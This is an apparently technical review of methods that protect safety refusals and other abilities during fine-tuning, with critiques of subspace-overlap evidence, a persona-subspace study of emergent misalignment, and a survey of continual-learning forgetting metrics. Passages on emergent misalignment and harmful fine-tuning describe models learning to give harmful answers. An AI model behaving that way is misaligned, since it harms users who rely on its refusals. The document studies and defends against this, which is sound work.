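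Ponkshe and colleagues found that projection hadn't damaged the smaller Qwen models generally, since scores on the MMLU knowledge test stayed within about a point. The models also refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests, so the lower harmfulness didn't come from refusing everything. The researchers repeated the projections in ten separate layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and found no layer where they separated safety from mathematics.

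All these projections were applied after training. Protecting directions during training might reduce accuracy less, because the optimiser could learn the mathematics in some other way. But it could also learn the harmful answers in some other way. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using alignment directions to clean up a finished update, but weaker evidence about projection during training.

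### Measuring the overlap between subspaces

Safety might still have a subspace that the alignment change doesn't reveal. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with one another. For two updates, they took the fewest output directions that hold a chosen share of each one's energy and called these bases Q₁ and Q₂, with k₁ and k₂ directions. Their measure is mode subspace overlap (MSO):

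$$\mathrm{MSO}=\frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2\rVert^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}$$

The MSO of two subspaces is 0 when they are orthogonal and 1 when one contains the other. Random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space have an expected MSO of max(k₁, k₂)/d, which can be high. For example, two planes at right angles in three-dimensional space share one line, so their MSO is 0.5, which is below the average of 0.67 for two random planes.

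Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. The researchers argue that if safety had its own subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should overlap most, because one builds safety and the other destroys it. That pair did not have the largest overlap in any layer or model. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most in the aligned models, while the useful and safety updates overlapped most in the models with the researchers' own safety tuning.

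This is evidence against a large subspace reserved for safety, but MSO could easily miss a small one. If each update has 500 main directions, sharing ten safety directions raises the overlap by at most 0.02. The useful and harmful updates start from the same aligned model and use the same training settings, which could increase their overlap regardless of the data. This doesn't explain the high overlap between the useful and safety updates.

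MSO also ignores signs. If one update moves a weight up and another moves it down, their overlap is still 1. The same limitation affects the study's comparison of activations, which used mathematics prompts and two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets didn't always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics prompts. But overlap can be complete even when the sign of the activation separates harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly, as it would if every harmful prompt had an activation of +1 along one line and every harmless prompt had −1.

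### Low rank does not mean exclusive

The gradients that SPF protects seem to support a different conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found that safety gradients were concentrated in a few directions in all three models they tested, not only in Llama. The ten largest directions accounted for 88% of the safety gradient's squared size in Mistral and 90% in Qwen, compared with 48% and 32% for mathematics and 32% and 40% for code.

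These numbers measure how few directions the safety gradient needs, but not whether other tasks use the same directions. Suppose the safety gradient lies entirely along (1, 0, 0). It has rank one regardless of the mathematics gradient, but a mathematics gradient of (0, 3, 4) has no component in that direction, while one of (3, 4, 0) has 36% of its squared length there.

To test exclusivity, a researcher would need to compare the energy-kept ratio of the mathematics gradient in the safety directions with the share expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues instead report the cosine between whole gradients. In their proof that the customer's task still makes progress, they assume that the protected subspace is random and independent of the customer's gradient. Under that assumption, projecting out ten of 4,096 directions would remove only 0.24% of the gradient's squared length on average. But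 SPF projects only when the two gradients conflict, which makes independence doubtful. The mathematics scores show that projection did little harm to mathematics performance in practice, but they don't measure how many directions the tasks share.

Part of the compactness may also come from the examples. An example with 30 tokens can't give a weight matrix a gradient of rank above 30, because each token adds one rank-one matrix. Refusals are often short and similar to one another, whereas solutions to math problems are longer and more varied. A fair comparison would use answers of the same length, including short, repetitive ones that have nothing to do with safety.

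SPF's ablations did not test random directions. Ten random directions would probably not match SPF's results on harmful data, because they would remove so little of each gradient. Ten directions from ordinary polite answers would be a more informative control.

### Three different places to look for directions

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that subspace-based defences face fundamental limits, but their main experiments concern weight changes, while methods such as SPF and OGPSA use gradients. The weight change from alignment is the sum of a long training process that also taught the model to follow instructions and format its answers. Its largest directions show where the weights moved most, whereas a safety gradient shows which small changes would affect refusals now.

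Suppose alignment training changed two weights by (10, 1), where the first controls the style of answers and the second controls refusals. The direction of this change lies almost entirely along the style weight. The gradient of the refusal loss lies along (0, 1), so only about 1% of its squared length is in the direction of the weight change. A comparison with a random direction could therefore show that the weight-change direction is useless for protecting refusals without casting doubt on the gradient direction.

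Methods that protect activation directions are also a separate case. GuardSpace can protect a layer's response to harmful prompts whether or not alignment training moved the weights in the same directions. The study's activation experiment is more relevant to these methods, but it measured overlap between prompts and didn't protect anything during training.

The researchers accept that a direction can strongly control refusals in a particular model, but they dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes only safety. SPF and OGPSA don't need a stable subspace, because they re-estimate their directions during training.

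Protection can also work when the protected capability shares its directions with others. Protecting shared directions can preserve several abilities at once, as GuardSpace seems to have done for refusals and general knowledge. Whether only one capability uses the directions matters more for how much the model can still learn, and for claims to have found a "safety subspace", than for whether the protection works.

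### Removing a persona from activations during training

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran the full comparison between chosen directions, random directions and no directions. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as reckless financial advice, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. The protected capability is good behaviour on those unrelated topics.

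Nadaf looked for directions in the model's activations that represent what kind of person is speaking. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one, so the difference in activations reflected the description. From this difference, Nadaf extracted up to four directions at each of three layers and fixed them before any fine-tuning.

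During training on bad financial advice, Nadaf subtracted these directions from the activations at every token:

$$h \leftarrow h-QQ^\top h$$

This changes what the model computes with, whereas the methods in the earlier sections change only its updates. A separate pair of runs left the activations alone and filtered the gradient instead. Another model judged the answers, and a second score measured how often the model gave the bad advice it had learned in its own domain:

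| What Nadaf changed | Subspace | Broad misalignment (%) | Bad advice in the trained domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 27.7 | 90.2 |
| Activations | Persona, removed | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Activations | Random, removed | 27.5 | 89.4 |
| Nothing (smaller adapter) | – | 26.7 | 80.1 |
| Gradient (smaller adapter) | Persona, removed | 26.6 | 81.9 |
| Gradient (smaller adapter) | Everything else, removed | 11.5 | 50.7 |

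The first three rows show that removing four arbitrary directions from these layers has no such effect. Two further experiments suggest that the persona directions are relevant. Adding one of them to the untouched model raised broad misalignment to as much as 45.4% while the answers remained coherent, and adding a random vector of the same size caused none. Removing the directions from an already misaligned model lowered the rate from 27.9% to 17.7%, while removing a random subspace resulted in 28.2%.

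The effect also lasted through a second pass over the data, when misalignment was 0.02% with the projection and 25.3% without it. Nadaf contrasts this with BLOCK-EM, a soft penalty under which misalignment returned in the second pass.

### What the persona experiment leaves uncertain

The random subspace matched the persona subspace in rank and layers but not in how much the model uses it. Four random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space account for about 0.08% of an activation's squared length on average, and the persona directions account for much more. Nadaf acknowledges the lack of a control matched for use. All three random runs also used the same randomly drawn subspace.

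The last column of the table shows a larger problem. Nadaf had allowed a loss of five percentage points in the trained domain, but the projection removed the bad advice completely. In the terms of the three-run test, the model may simply have learned less. The two scores also aren't independent, because both come from the same alignment rating, and anything that makes all answers look better lowers both. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the projection stopped bad behaviour from spreading or stopped the model from learning bad advice at all.

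Nadaf also switched off the projection before testing, so the zeros were measured with the model's persona component restored. The model may have learned something harmful while that component was missing, and restoring the component may then have made its answers more careful again.

The persona directions overlap with a direction that represents the model's usual assistant character, so removing them might have reduced misalignment by disrupting ordinary assistant behaviour. Misalignment was still 0.0% when Nadaf removed that overlap from the persona directions before repeating the experiment, which is evidence against this explanation. All of these results come from one model and a single-author paper, so they need to be replicated on other models and by other researchers.

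### Why filtering the gradient did nothing

The gradient runs trained adapters on two kinds of weight matrix and the activation runs on seven, so the fair comparison for 26.6% is 26.7%, not 0.0%. The filter combined the persona directions from all three layers, at most 12 in total, and stopped the two kinds of matrix from learning to write into those directions.

It may have failed partly because there was little to remove. In published models with the same kind of misalignment, Nadaf found that the persona component made up 0.3% of the weight change, about as much as a random subspace of the same size would. Training can still alter the persona indirectly, because the frozen weights carry changes from one direction into another.

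Suppose a layer's output passes through a frozen matrix that swaps its two entries, and the persona direction after the swap is (1, 0). A filter that blocks the layer from writing (1, 0) still lets it write (0, 1). The frozen matrix then turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), so the persona changes fully even though the leakage is zero.

A direction that controls behaviour in the activations can therefore be the wrong one for gradient projection to remove from weight updates. This applies most directly to filters on what a layer writes. It applies less to GPM and GuardSpace, which use activation directions on the input side, or to OGPSA and SPF, whose loss gradients already account for later layers. In the swap example, the gradient of a loss that depends on the persona would point along (0, 1) at the first layer, which is the direction that needs protection.

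The run that kept only the persona component of the gradient is harder to interpret. Misalignment was lower, at 11.5%, but the model also gave much less bad advice in the trained domain. Confining an adapter to any 12 directions might have done the same, and Nadaf did not test this filter with random directions.

Nadaf ran a random-direction control in a separate experiment, which used eight directions taken from the weight changes of three misaligned models. Nadaf measured the model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones as a difference in log-probability. Blocking the eight directions during training lowered this preference by 0.541, while blocking random directions lowered it by 0.149. The random control thus accounted for more than a quarter of the apparent benefit, and when Nadaf grouped related questions, the evidence for an effect was borderline (p = 0.052).

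The weight directions were not exclusive to misalignment either. Blocking them reduced a similar score for portraying a bad character on request from 9.31 to 3.50, while the score was 9.56 under the random control. Even directions that pass a random control may not be enough to protect a capability, because, as *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) argues, other routes to the same behavioural change can lie outside any small set of protected directions.

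## Measuring forgetting with continual-learning scores

Any comparison between chosen and random directions depends on how the experimenter scores what the model has kept. Continual-learning researchers have standard scores for this, and papers on protecting language models often use them. These scores all summarise the same table of test results, but in different ways, and papers sometimes use the same name for different calculations.

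### The accuracy matrix and its summaries

Suppose a model learns T tasks one after another, and a researcher tests it after each one. The accuracy matrix R holds the results. Its entry R_{i,j} is the score on task j after training on task i. The diagonal entries, R_{j,j}, are the scores on each task just after the model learned it, and the entries below the diagonal are later scores on the same tasks. These invented results are for three tasks:

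| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 84 | – | – |
| After training on task 2 | 90 | 80 | – |
| After training on task 3 | 84 | 74 | 88 |

Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}$$

In the example, the average after the last stage is 82. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity for general continual learning*, also report a score for the whole sequence. After each stage they average the scores on the tasks learned so far, then take the mean of those stage averages. The stage averages here are 84, 85 and 82, so the score is 83.7.

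Both averages mix learning with forgetting. Task 2's final score of 74 would count the same if the model had never done better than 74. Backward transfer (BWT) isolates the change since each task was new:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\right)$$

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced this score together with GEM, and the accuracy changes they reported on rotated digits are BWT scores. A negative score means forgetting. In the example, accuracy on task 1 ends where it began and accuracy on task 2 ends 6 points lower, so BWT is −3.

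Average forgetting compares the final score with the best earlier one:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{j\le i\le T-1} R_{i,j}-R_{T,j}\right)$$

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues introduced average forgetting in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018). In the example, tasks 1 and 2 each end 6 points below their best scores of 90 and 80, so average forgetting is 6.

The two scores differ because training on task 2 raised the task 1 score from 84 to 90, and training on task 3 removed that gain. BWT leaves out this rise and fall, while average forgetting counts the fall. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (Smith, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that average forgetting can never be smaller than −BWT, because the best earlier score is at least as high as the score just after learning. The two quantities are equal when every task's score is highest just after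 the model learns it.

The right score depends on which earlier version of the model is the baseline. If a developer promised that task 1 performance would stay as good as it was at first, the developer kept that promise. But if people had been using the middle version, task 1 performance fell by 6 points for them.

### One name, several formulas

Not all papers define BWT as above. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022), which tests image classifiers on photographs from successive years, defines backward transfer as the average of the scores below the diagonal, which measures the level of accuracy rather than the change in it. It reports a backward transfer of 76.5% for one method. Under the usual definition, that would mean accuracy on earlier tasks rose by an average of 76.5 percentage points. Under CLEAR's definition, a model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% scores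 higher than one that stays at 76%.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FreeMOCA*, a paper on detecting malicious software, do measure a change, but they average it over every later stage instead of only the last one. They then define forgetting as the size of BWT when BWT is negative, and as zero otherwise. These are the values for the three-task example:

| Score | What it averages | Value |
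|---|---|---|
| BWT, usual definition | Final score minus score just after learning | −3 |
| Average forgetting, usual definition | Best earlier score minus final score | 6 |
| BWT in Lin and colleagues | All scores below the diagonal | 82.7 |
| BWT in Asadi and colleagues | Every later score minus score just after learning | 0 |
| Forgetting in Asadi and colleagues | Size of their BWT if negative, otherwise zero | 0 |

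By Asadi and colleagues' formulas, this model has zero forgetting because task 1's temporary gain of 6 points cancels task 2's loss of 6. On a benchmark of Android malware, they report a BWT of 0.148 for their own method, on a scale where 1 is 100%. Their formula converts this to zero forgetting, which they describe as perfect retention. But BWT is an average, so it could be positive even if the model had become worse at recognising some of the older malware.

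The same results table also seems to mix definitions of forgetting. It gives a rival method a positive BWT of 0.0144, which should mean zero forgetting, but lists its forgetting as 0.0589. Readers therefore can't safely compare the two methods' forgetting scores.

Some papers calculate BWT from loss instead of accuracy, which reverses its sign. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; not the team that developed OGPSA) defines BWT as the average rise in loss on earlier tasks, so positive values mean forgetting and lower is better.

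### When a gain hides a loss

Suppose the insurance firm wants to protect translation in both directions. The model's score rises from 80 to 90 for German to English and falls from 80 to 70 for English to German. BWT is zero, although the model has lost 10 points in one direction.

Average forgetting may not help, because under the formula above, a task that ends on its best score ever contributes a negative amount. German to English therefore contributes −10, and the average is again zero. Setting negative contributions to zero gives an average of 5. Smith and colleagues seem to do this, since they state that a task's forgetting is never negative and report 0.0% for methods with slightly positive BWT. However, their printed formula doesn't include this step.

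A-GEM has the same weakness during training, because it checks each update against an average gradient. In both cases, the remedy is to treat each protected task separately. A report that lists each task's change and identifies the worst one would be a few lines longer, and it would show the 10-point loss. The score on a single test is also an average over its items, so it can obscure losses too, which is the reason for counting item flips.

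### A single fine-tuning run

Most developers fine-tune a language model once and not on a sequence of tasks. There is no moment at which it "learned translation", and so no diagonal entry for translation. The usual substitute is the score before fine-tuning. With R_{0,j} for the score on benchmark j before fine-tuning and R_{1,j} for the score after it, the average change over n protected benchmarks is

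$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(R_{1,j}-R_{0,j}\right)$$

If each benchmark has only one earlier score, that score is also the best earlier one. Average forgetting is then backward transfer with its sign reversed, so reporting both is redundant unless the developer also tests the model during training.

In a sequence of tasks, the tasks themselves determine the columns of the matrix. Here the developer has to choose them, and an ability without a column can disappear without affecting the result. The OGPSA experiments on Qwen2.5-7B show how much the choice matters. These are the average changes after safety training, calculated from the published scores:

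| Benchmarks in the average | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU only | −1.4 | −2.9 |
| MMLU, IFEval, SimpleQA and AdvGLUE | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| The same four and two safety tests | +12.2 | +15.2 |

The four general tests together support the conclusion that safety training did considerable harm and that projection reduced it. A developer who tested only broad knowledge with MMLU would conclude the opposite. If the safety tests are added to the average, it no longer shows any forgetting, because safety was the new task and its scores rose by about 50 points. The new task's score belongs in a separate column of the report, not in the average.

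A benchmark also can't show much forgetting if the model scored poorly on it before training. The model scored 3.33% on SimpleQA before training, so it could lose at most 3.33 points, even if it forgot every fact the test covers. On a four-option test, if a model starts close to 25%, its score can barely fall, because guessing gives the same result. It makes sense to choose benchmarks before training, and to pick ones on which the original model does well.

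Even a well-chosen benchmark shows only that a score fell, not what kind of loss caused it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, distinguish two kinds in a simplified model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. Either the old behaviour itself becomes distorted, or it stays intact and the model stops producing it. If β is the share of outputs that follow the old behaviour, and the two behaviours never produce the same output, then ordinary training on new examples minimises

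$$\log\frac{1}{1-\beta} + \text{a term that does not depend on } \beta$$

This is smallest at β = 0. Training therefore eliminates the old behaviour, even when the model's version of it is still perfect. A benchmark would give such a model the same low score as one that had lost the ability.

### Collapses that the scores leave out

All these scores use tests run at the end of a task. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) instead tested models after every update. It found that accuracy on old tasks fell sharply when training on a new task began, then recovered as training continued, and it named this temporary drop the stability gap. The gap appeared with rehearsal, penalties on weight changes, and methods that constrain the gradient as GEM does. A projection that scores well at the end of training may therefore not have protected the capability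 throughout.

A temporary drop may not matter to the insurance firm, which deploys only the finished model. It matters a great deal for a system that keeps learning while people use it, because the model may answer harmful requests on Monday even if it refuses them by the end of each week. It also matters to anyone who stops training early, because the checkpoint they choose may fall within the drop.

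Testing only at the end of each task can miss a collapse, and the usual formulas can discard one that does appear in the matrix. If a model scores 84, then 10, then 84 on task 1, its BWT for that task is zero because the first and last scores are equal. Its forgetting is also zero because the best earlier score equals the final one. To reveal the collapse, a report has to include the lowest score since the model learned the task.

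Sun, Zhou and colleagues found a real case when they trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter on five tasks in a row. After the fourth task, the loss on three earlier tasks had risen above 14, while it stayed below 4 in every run that trained only a selected part of the adapter. The loss came down again during the fifth task, and the unstable run ended with a BWT of 0.176, compared with 0.373 for a run at the same rank that trained a random tenth of the adapter. Lower is better here, so the unstable run would have ranked ahead on BWT alone, and the researchers warn against reading its score that way. This collapse isn't the stability gap itself, because it was still visible at the end of a task. A briefer collapse would not have shown up in their records.

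### Comparing methods that have learned equally much

A model that never changes its weights has a BWT of exactly zero. A method that barely learns the new task scores near zero, so it can look like the best protection in a table of forgetting scores.

Smith and colleagues, for example, split a set of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, and the classifier always had to choose among all the digits it had seen so far. Learning without Forgetting, an older method, keeps the network's outputs close to what they were before the new task. Generative replay trains on imitations of old examples. Smith and colleagues' own method, 4MAS, does this with two paired networks.

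| Method | Final average accuracy (%) | BWT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.7 | −79.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 24.2 | +0.1 |
| Generative replay | 94.5 | −8.9 |
| 4MAS | 98.3 | −1.2 |

Learning without Forgetting has the best backward transfer (BWT) score but is nearly useless. Smith and colleagues conclude that it gains stability by learning less, and that BWT alone does not indicate success.

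Final average accuracy shows the failure here because the later tasks make up most of the average. It is much less useful for a single fine-tuning run. If a developer averages ten protected benchmarks with one new task, a method that scores 40 instead of 80 on the new task loses only 3.6 points on the average, which a small gain in retention would offset.

A fair comparison looks at both runs at the same level of new learning, which the firm can do with saved checkpoints from its unprotected run. Suppose the protected run ends with a summarising score of 70 and a translation score of 87, and the unprotected run ends with 80 and 82. The protection seems to have saved 5 points of translation. But if the unprotected run's translation score was 84 when its summarising score was 70, the protection saved only 3 points.

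One pair of checkpoints may not show which method is better, because the trade-off also depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. It is better to run each method at several settings and plot the protected score against the new-task score. A method is better if its curve is higher over the range of new-task scores the developer would accept. Each method also needs the same amount of tuning, or the comparison may favor the one its inventors tuned most carefully.

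### Random and gradient-chosen masks

The main experiment of Sun, Zhou and colleagues shows how much a conclusion can depend on the measure. They tested whether gradients are a good guide to which weights to train. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, with rank-16 LoRA adapters, on programming, medical questions, legal questions, mathematics and creative writing in turn, using 500 examples for each. A mask left about 1.65 million adapter entries trainable and froze the rest. The trainable entries were either those with the largest average gradients on 64 general examples or a random selection.

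A mask selects weights to train, whereas a projection selects directions to leave alone, so this isn't a test of the methods in the earlier sections. It does resemble the random-direction control, and it shows how easily such a control can go wrong. A LoRA update is the product BA, and B starts at zero. With α as a constant scaling factor, the gradient for A is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \alpha B^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = 0$$

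A gradient mask chosen at the start therefore takes all its entries from B, while an ordinary random mask takes them from both matrices. With that mismatch, the two masks had almost the same loss-based BWT over five random seeds (0.437 for gradient, 0.428 for random). When both masks were limited to the same number of entries from B alone, the random mask led to less forgetting in each of seven seeds.

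These averages, calculated from the losses for each seed on the four earlier tasks, show where the difference came from:

| Loss on the four earlier tasks | Random mask | Gradient mask | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after learning each task | 1.592 | 1.518 | −0.074 |
| At the end of training | 1.886 | 1.967 | +0.081 |
| Rise (BWT) | 0.294 | 0.449 | +0.155 |

Almost half of the gap in BWT comes from the random mask learning the tasks less well. Its loss just after learning was higher than the gradient mask's in all 35 combinations of seed and task. The rest is a real advantage at the end of training, when the random mask had the lower loss on old tasks in six of the seven seeds. That advantage is less robust than the BWT result, because leaving out any one of three particular seeds makes it statistically insignificant. The comparison also doesn't control for how well each mask learned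 the tasks, so a gradient-mask run that stopped a little earlier on each task might have forgotten less too.

The accuracy results were inconclusive. The researchers could score accuracy reliably only on the medical and legal questions, which have fixed answer options. Averaged over the seven seeds, accuracy-based BWT was 0.94 percentage points better with the gradient mask than with the random mask, with a 95% interval from 2.91 points worse to 4.80 points better. The researchers had decided in advance to count the random mask as no worse if the data ruled out a disadvantage of 4 points (the non-inferiority margin). The interval extends beyond 4 points, so the random mask missed this criterion. Seven seeds were too few to rule out a disadvantage of that size, but the result doesn't show that the random mask retains accuracy less well.

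The medical questions account for 80% of the difference in loss-based BWT. Their loss rose by about 1.0 with the random mask and 1.5 with the gradient mask, yet the accuracy scores didn't distinguish the two masks. Loss can change a lot while accuracy stays the same, or the reverse, because accuracy depends only on which option the model finds most probable. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.9, and training lowers it to 0.4 while the other three options get 0.2 each. The loss rises by 0.81, but the model still picks the right answer. If the right option instead falls from 0.26 to 0.24 while a rival rises from 0.25 to 0.26, the loss rises by only 0.08, but the model now picks the wrong answer.

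Loss is therefore good at detecting small differences between methods, since every change in probability affects it. But it's weaker evidence that anyone using the model would notice those differences. In the Fora experiments on translation, perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, similarly separated the methods much more clearly than translation quality did.

Accuracy can also be misleading. In mathematics, the loss fell with training, but accuracy never rose above 4% and ended at zero with every mask. Between 81% and 90% of the model's solutions hit the 256-token limit before finishing, so the scoring program often took an intermediate number for the answer. The researchers therefore left mathematics out of the accuracy results. Otherwise, they could have reported the zero scores as complete forgetting, although the test had never measured the skill properly.

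Absolute BWT values also don't carry over between experiments. BWT for the same method and seed differed by as much as 0.12 between sessions, most of the gap between the two masks, so the researchers compared masks only within a session. In a single run with the task order reversed, BWT was about 0.11 for every mask, compared with about 0.42 in the usual order. The random mask's advantage did reappear on different hardware and in all four seeds on Phi-2, a model from another family.

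A developer who promises that a model will still answer medical questions correctly has to use accuracy as the main measure, with loss as an early sign of trouble. This requires more runs, and with the variation in this study, it would take roughly twenty seeds to narrow the accuracy interval to two points on either side.

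## Comparing the same answers before and after fine-tuning

A model's benchmark score can stay the same after fine-tuning even if the model loses some correct answers and gains others. To see both changes, a developer has to keep the result for every item and compare the results from before and after fine-tuning. Harmon and colleagues argue that this matters most for factual knowledge, because recalling one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

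### Lost and gained answers

An item flip is a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose the insurance firm tests its model on 1,000 sentences, each with four possible translations, before and after fine-tuning. These are invented results:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 55 | 145 | 200 |
| Total | 795 | 205 | 1,000 |

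The score falls only from 80.0% to 79.5%, but 60 of the 800 answers that were right before fine-tuning, or 7.5%, are now wrong. Even if the score had stayed at exactly 80%, anywhere from none to 200 of those 800 answers could have become wrong.

Harmon and colleagues define forgetting F as the share of all N items that flip from right to wrong, and backward transfer BT as the share that flip the other way:

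$$F=\frac{\text{lost answers}}{N},\qquad BT=\frac{\text{gained answers}}{N}$$

In the example, F is 6.0% and BT is 5.5%. The change in accuracy is BT − F, or −0.5 points. This version of backward transfer counts only gains, so it can't be negative, unlike the task-level BWT used in continual learning.

The same count works for refusals if the developer separates harmful requests from harmless ones. An item is lost if the model used to refuse a harmful request and now answers it, or used to answer a harmless question and now refuses it. For free translation, where answers are not simply right or wrong, the firm could have a translator mark each one as acceptable or not.

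### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a model can guess right before training and wrong afterwards without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many flips come from such luck. They assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. A share (k − 1)/k of its guesses is then wrong. Every wrong answer is a guess, so a model with accuracy a must also have guessed right on a share of items equal to

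$$x=\frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

To estimate lucky losses, they multiply this share before training by the error rate after training. They subtract the result from F and set any negative value to zero:

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\qquad F_{\text{true}}=\max(F-F_{\text{chance}},\,0)$$

The chance term for gains has the same value, so the correction does not affect the net change unless one of the results would be negative. In the firm's test, the chance term is 0.067 × 0.205, or 1.4%. Corrected forgetting is 4.6% and corrected backward transfer is 4.1%.

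Harmon and colleagues illustrate the formula with a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. The chance term is (0.2/3) × 0.3 = 0.02, so corrected forgetting should be 8%. They give about 6%, and the version published at the 2026 ICLR conference still has that figure. The formula is the same, so the mistake affects only the example.

The example also fits the guessing model poorly. If accuracy fell by 10 points and raw forgetting was 10%, then no items went from wrong to right, but the formula predicts that 2% of items should have done so by luck.

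### The ceiling on forgetting

Because a low starting score leaves little to lose, Harmon and colleagues report the largest possible loss next to the measured one. This ceiling is the accuracy before training minus the lucky guesses:

$$F_{\max}=\max\left(\frac{k\,a_{\text{pre}}-1}{k-1},\,0\right)$$

For the firm's model, the ceiling is 73.3%. A model that starts at 40% on four options has a ceiling of only 20%.

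Dividing the loss by the ceiling estimates what share of its knowledge the model lost. The paper's introduction describes corrected forgetting as a fraction of this kind, but the formula divides by all items, including those the model never knew. The difference can change how a trend looks. When Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 base models further on code, these were the results for four model sizes:

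| Model size | Forgetting (% of all items) | Ceiling (%) | Forgetting as a share of the ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 6.8 | 50.9 | 13.4 |
| 7B | 7.6 | 60.4 | 12.6 |
| 14B | 8.0 | 71.8 | 11.1 |
| 32B | 6.4 | 74.6 | 8.6 |

Forgetting falls with each increase in model size when it is measured as a share of the ceiling, which is the most each model could have lost. As a share of all items, it rises with size up to 14B and then falls. The first measure therefore supports the conclusion that larger models forget slightly less much more clearly.

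### Where the correction fails

Real models don't guess uniformly. A model that can rule out two of four options guesses right half the time, so it has more lucky answers than the formula allows for.

Repeated guesses are not independent either. A model may favour the same option whenever it is unsure, and light fine-tuning may not change that. In the extreme case, the model repeats every guess, so guessing causes no flips. The formula would still subtract 1.4% in the firm's test, leaving 14 genuine losses uncounted.

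A less obvious problem has the opposite effect. The formula multiplies the share of lucky answers by the error rate over all items, but lucky answers occur only on items the model doesn't know, where it is much more likely to be wrong the next time.

Suppose the firm tests its original model twice, and the model guesses independently each time. It reliably gets about 733 questions right and guesses on the other 267, getting 67 of them right. On the second test, three-quarters of those 67 guesses will be wrong, so it loses about 50 correct answers. It also gains about 50, a quarter of the 200 it had wrong. The formula attributes only 67 × 0.2, or about 13, of the losses to chance. The firm would therefore count the other 37 as forgetting, a rate of 3.7%, even though the model hasn't changed.

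If the model learns none of the items it didn't know before fine-tuning, the expected share of lucky losses is (1 − a_pre)/k. In the example where accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, that share is 5% rather than 2%. The right correction depends on which items the model guesses and how it guesses them, and neither can be determined from overall accuracies.

### Forgetting in released models

Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to each of their almost 30 combinations of model and further training. Their main analysis uses 12 benchmarks with close to 100 subtopics, and the appendix adds six sets of mathematics problems. They ran each test with at least three random seeds and, in most cases, let the models write up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

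The table shows corrected forgetting and backward transfer over all categories, as percentages of all items. Base models have not been trained to follow instructions. R1-Distill models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and s1.1 and LIMO were trained on small sets of worked solutions.

| Further training | Resulting models | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code text, from a base model | Qwen2.5-Coder, four sizes | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
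| Mathematical text, from a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction following | Nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ-32B and three R1-Distill models | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, little data, from a chat model | s1.1 and LIMO, five models | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
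| Reasoning, much data | INTELLECT-2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning, much data | OpenThinker, three models | 2.9–12.6 | 5.3–9.7 |
| Reasoning about code, much data | Two Nemotron models | 14.9–17.7 | 5.8–6.7 |
| Mathematics, much data | OpenMath2-8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is under 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that. By this standard, forgetting was low in most of the models. But "low" can still mean that one item in twelve changed from right to wrong. During instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct went from right to wrong on 8.9% of items and from wrong to right on 8.6%, so its average score hardly changed.

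An overall average can hide a large loss in one category. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gained 8.9% and lost 8.0% overall, but in the knowledge category it gained 5.1% and lost 23.4%. The Llama model gained 3.9% and lost 25.3% in the culture category. These category names are broader than their contents. Culture consists of only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so the result is good evidence of a loss on those tasks but weak evidence about culture in general.

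Training on narrow data did the most damage. The two Nemotron models and OpenMath2 each lost more than twice as much as they gained, while the OpenThinker models, which were trained on a broader mix, mostly did better. Harmon and colleagues found no consistent difference between learning from written examples and reinforcement learning. They also found that averaging the weights from before and after training didn't reliably reduce forgetting. None of these comparisons isolates one cause, because the models' developers varied data, training method and starting point together.

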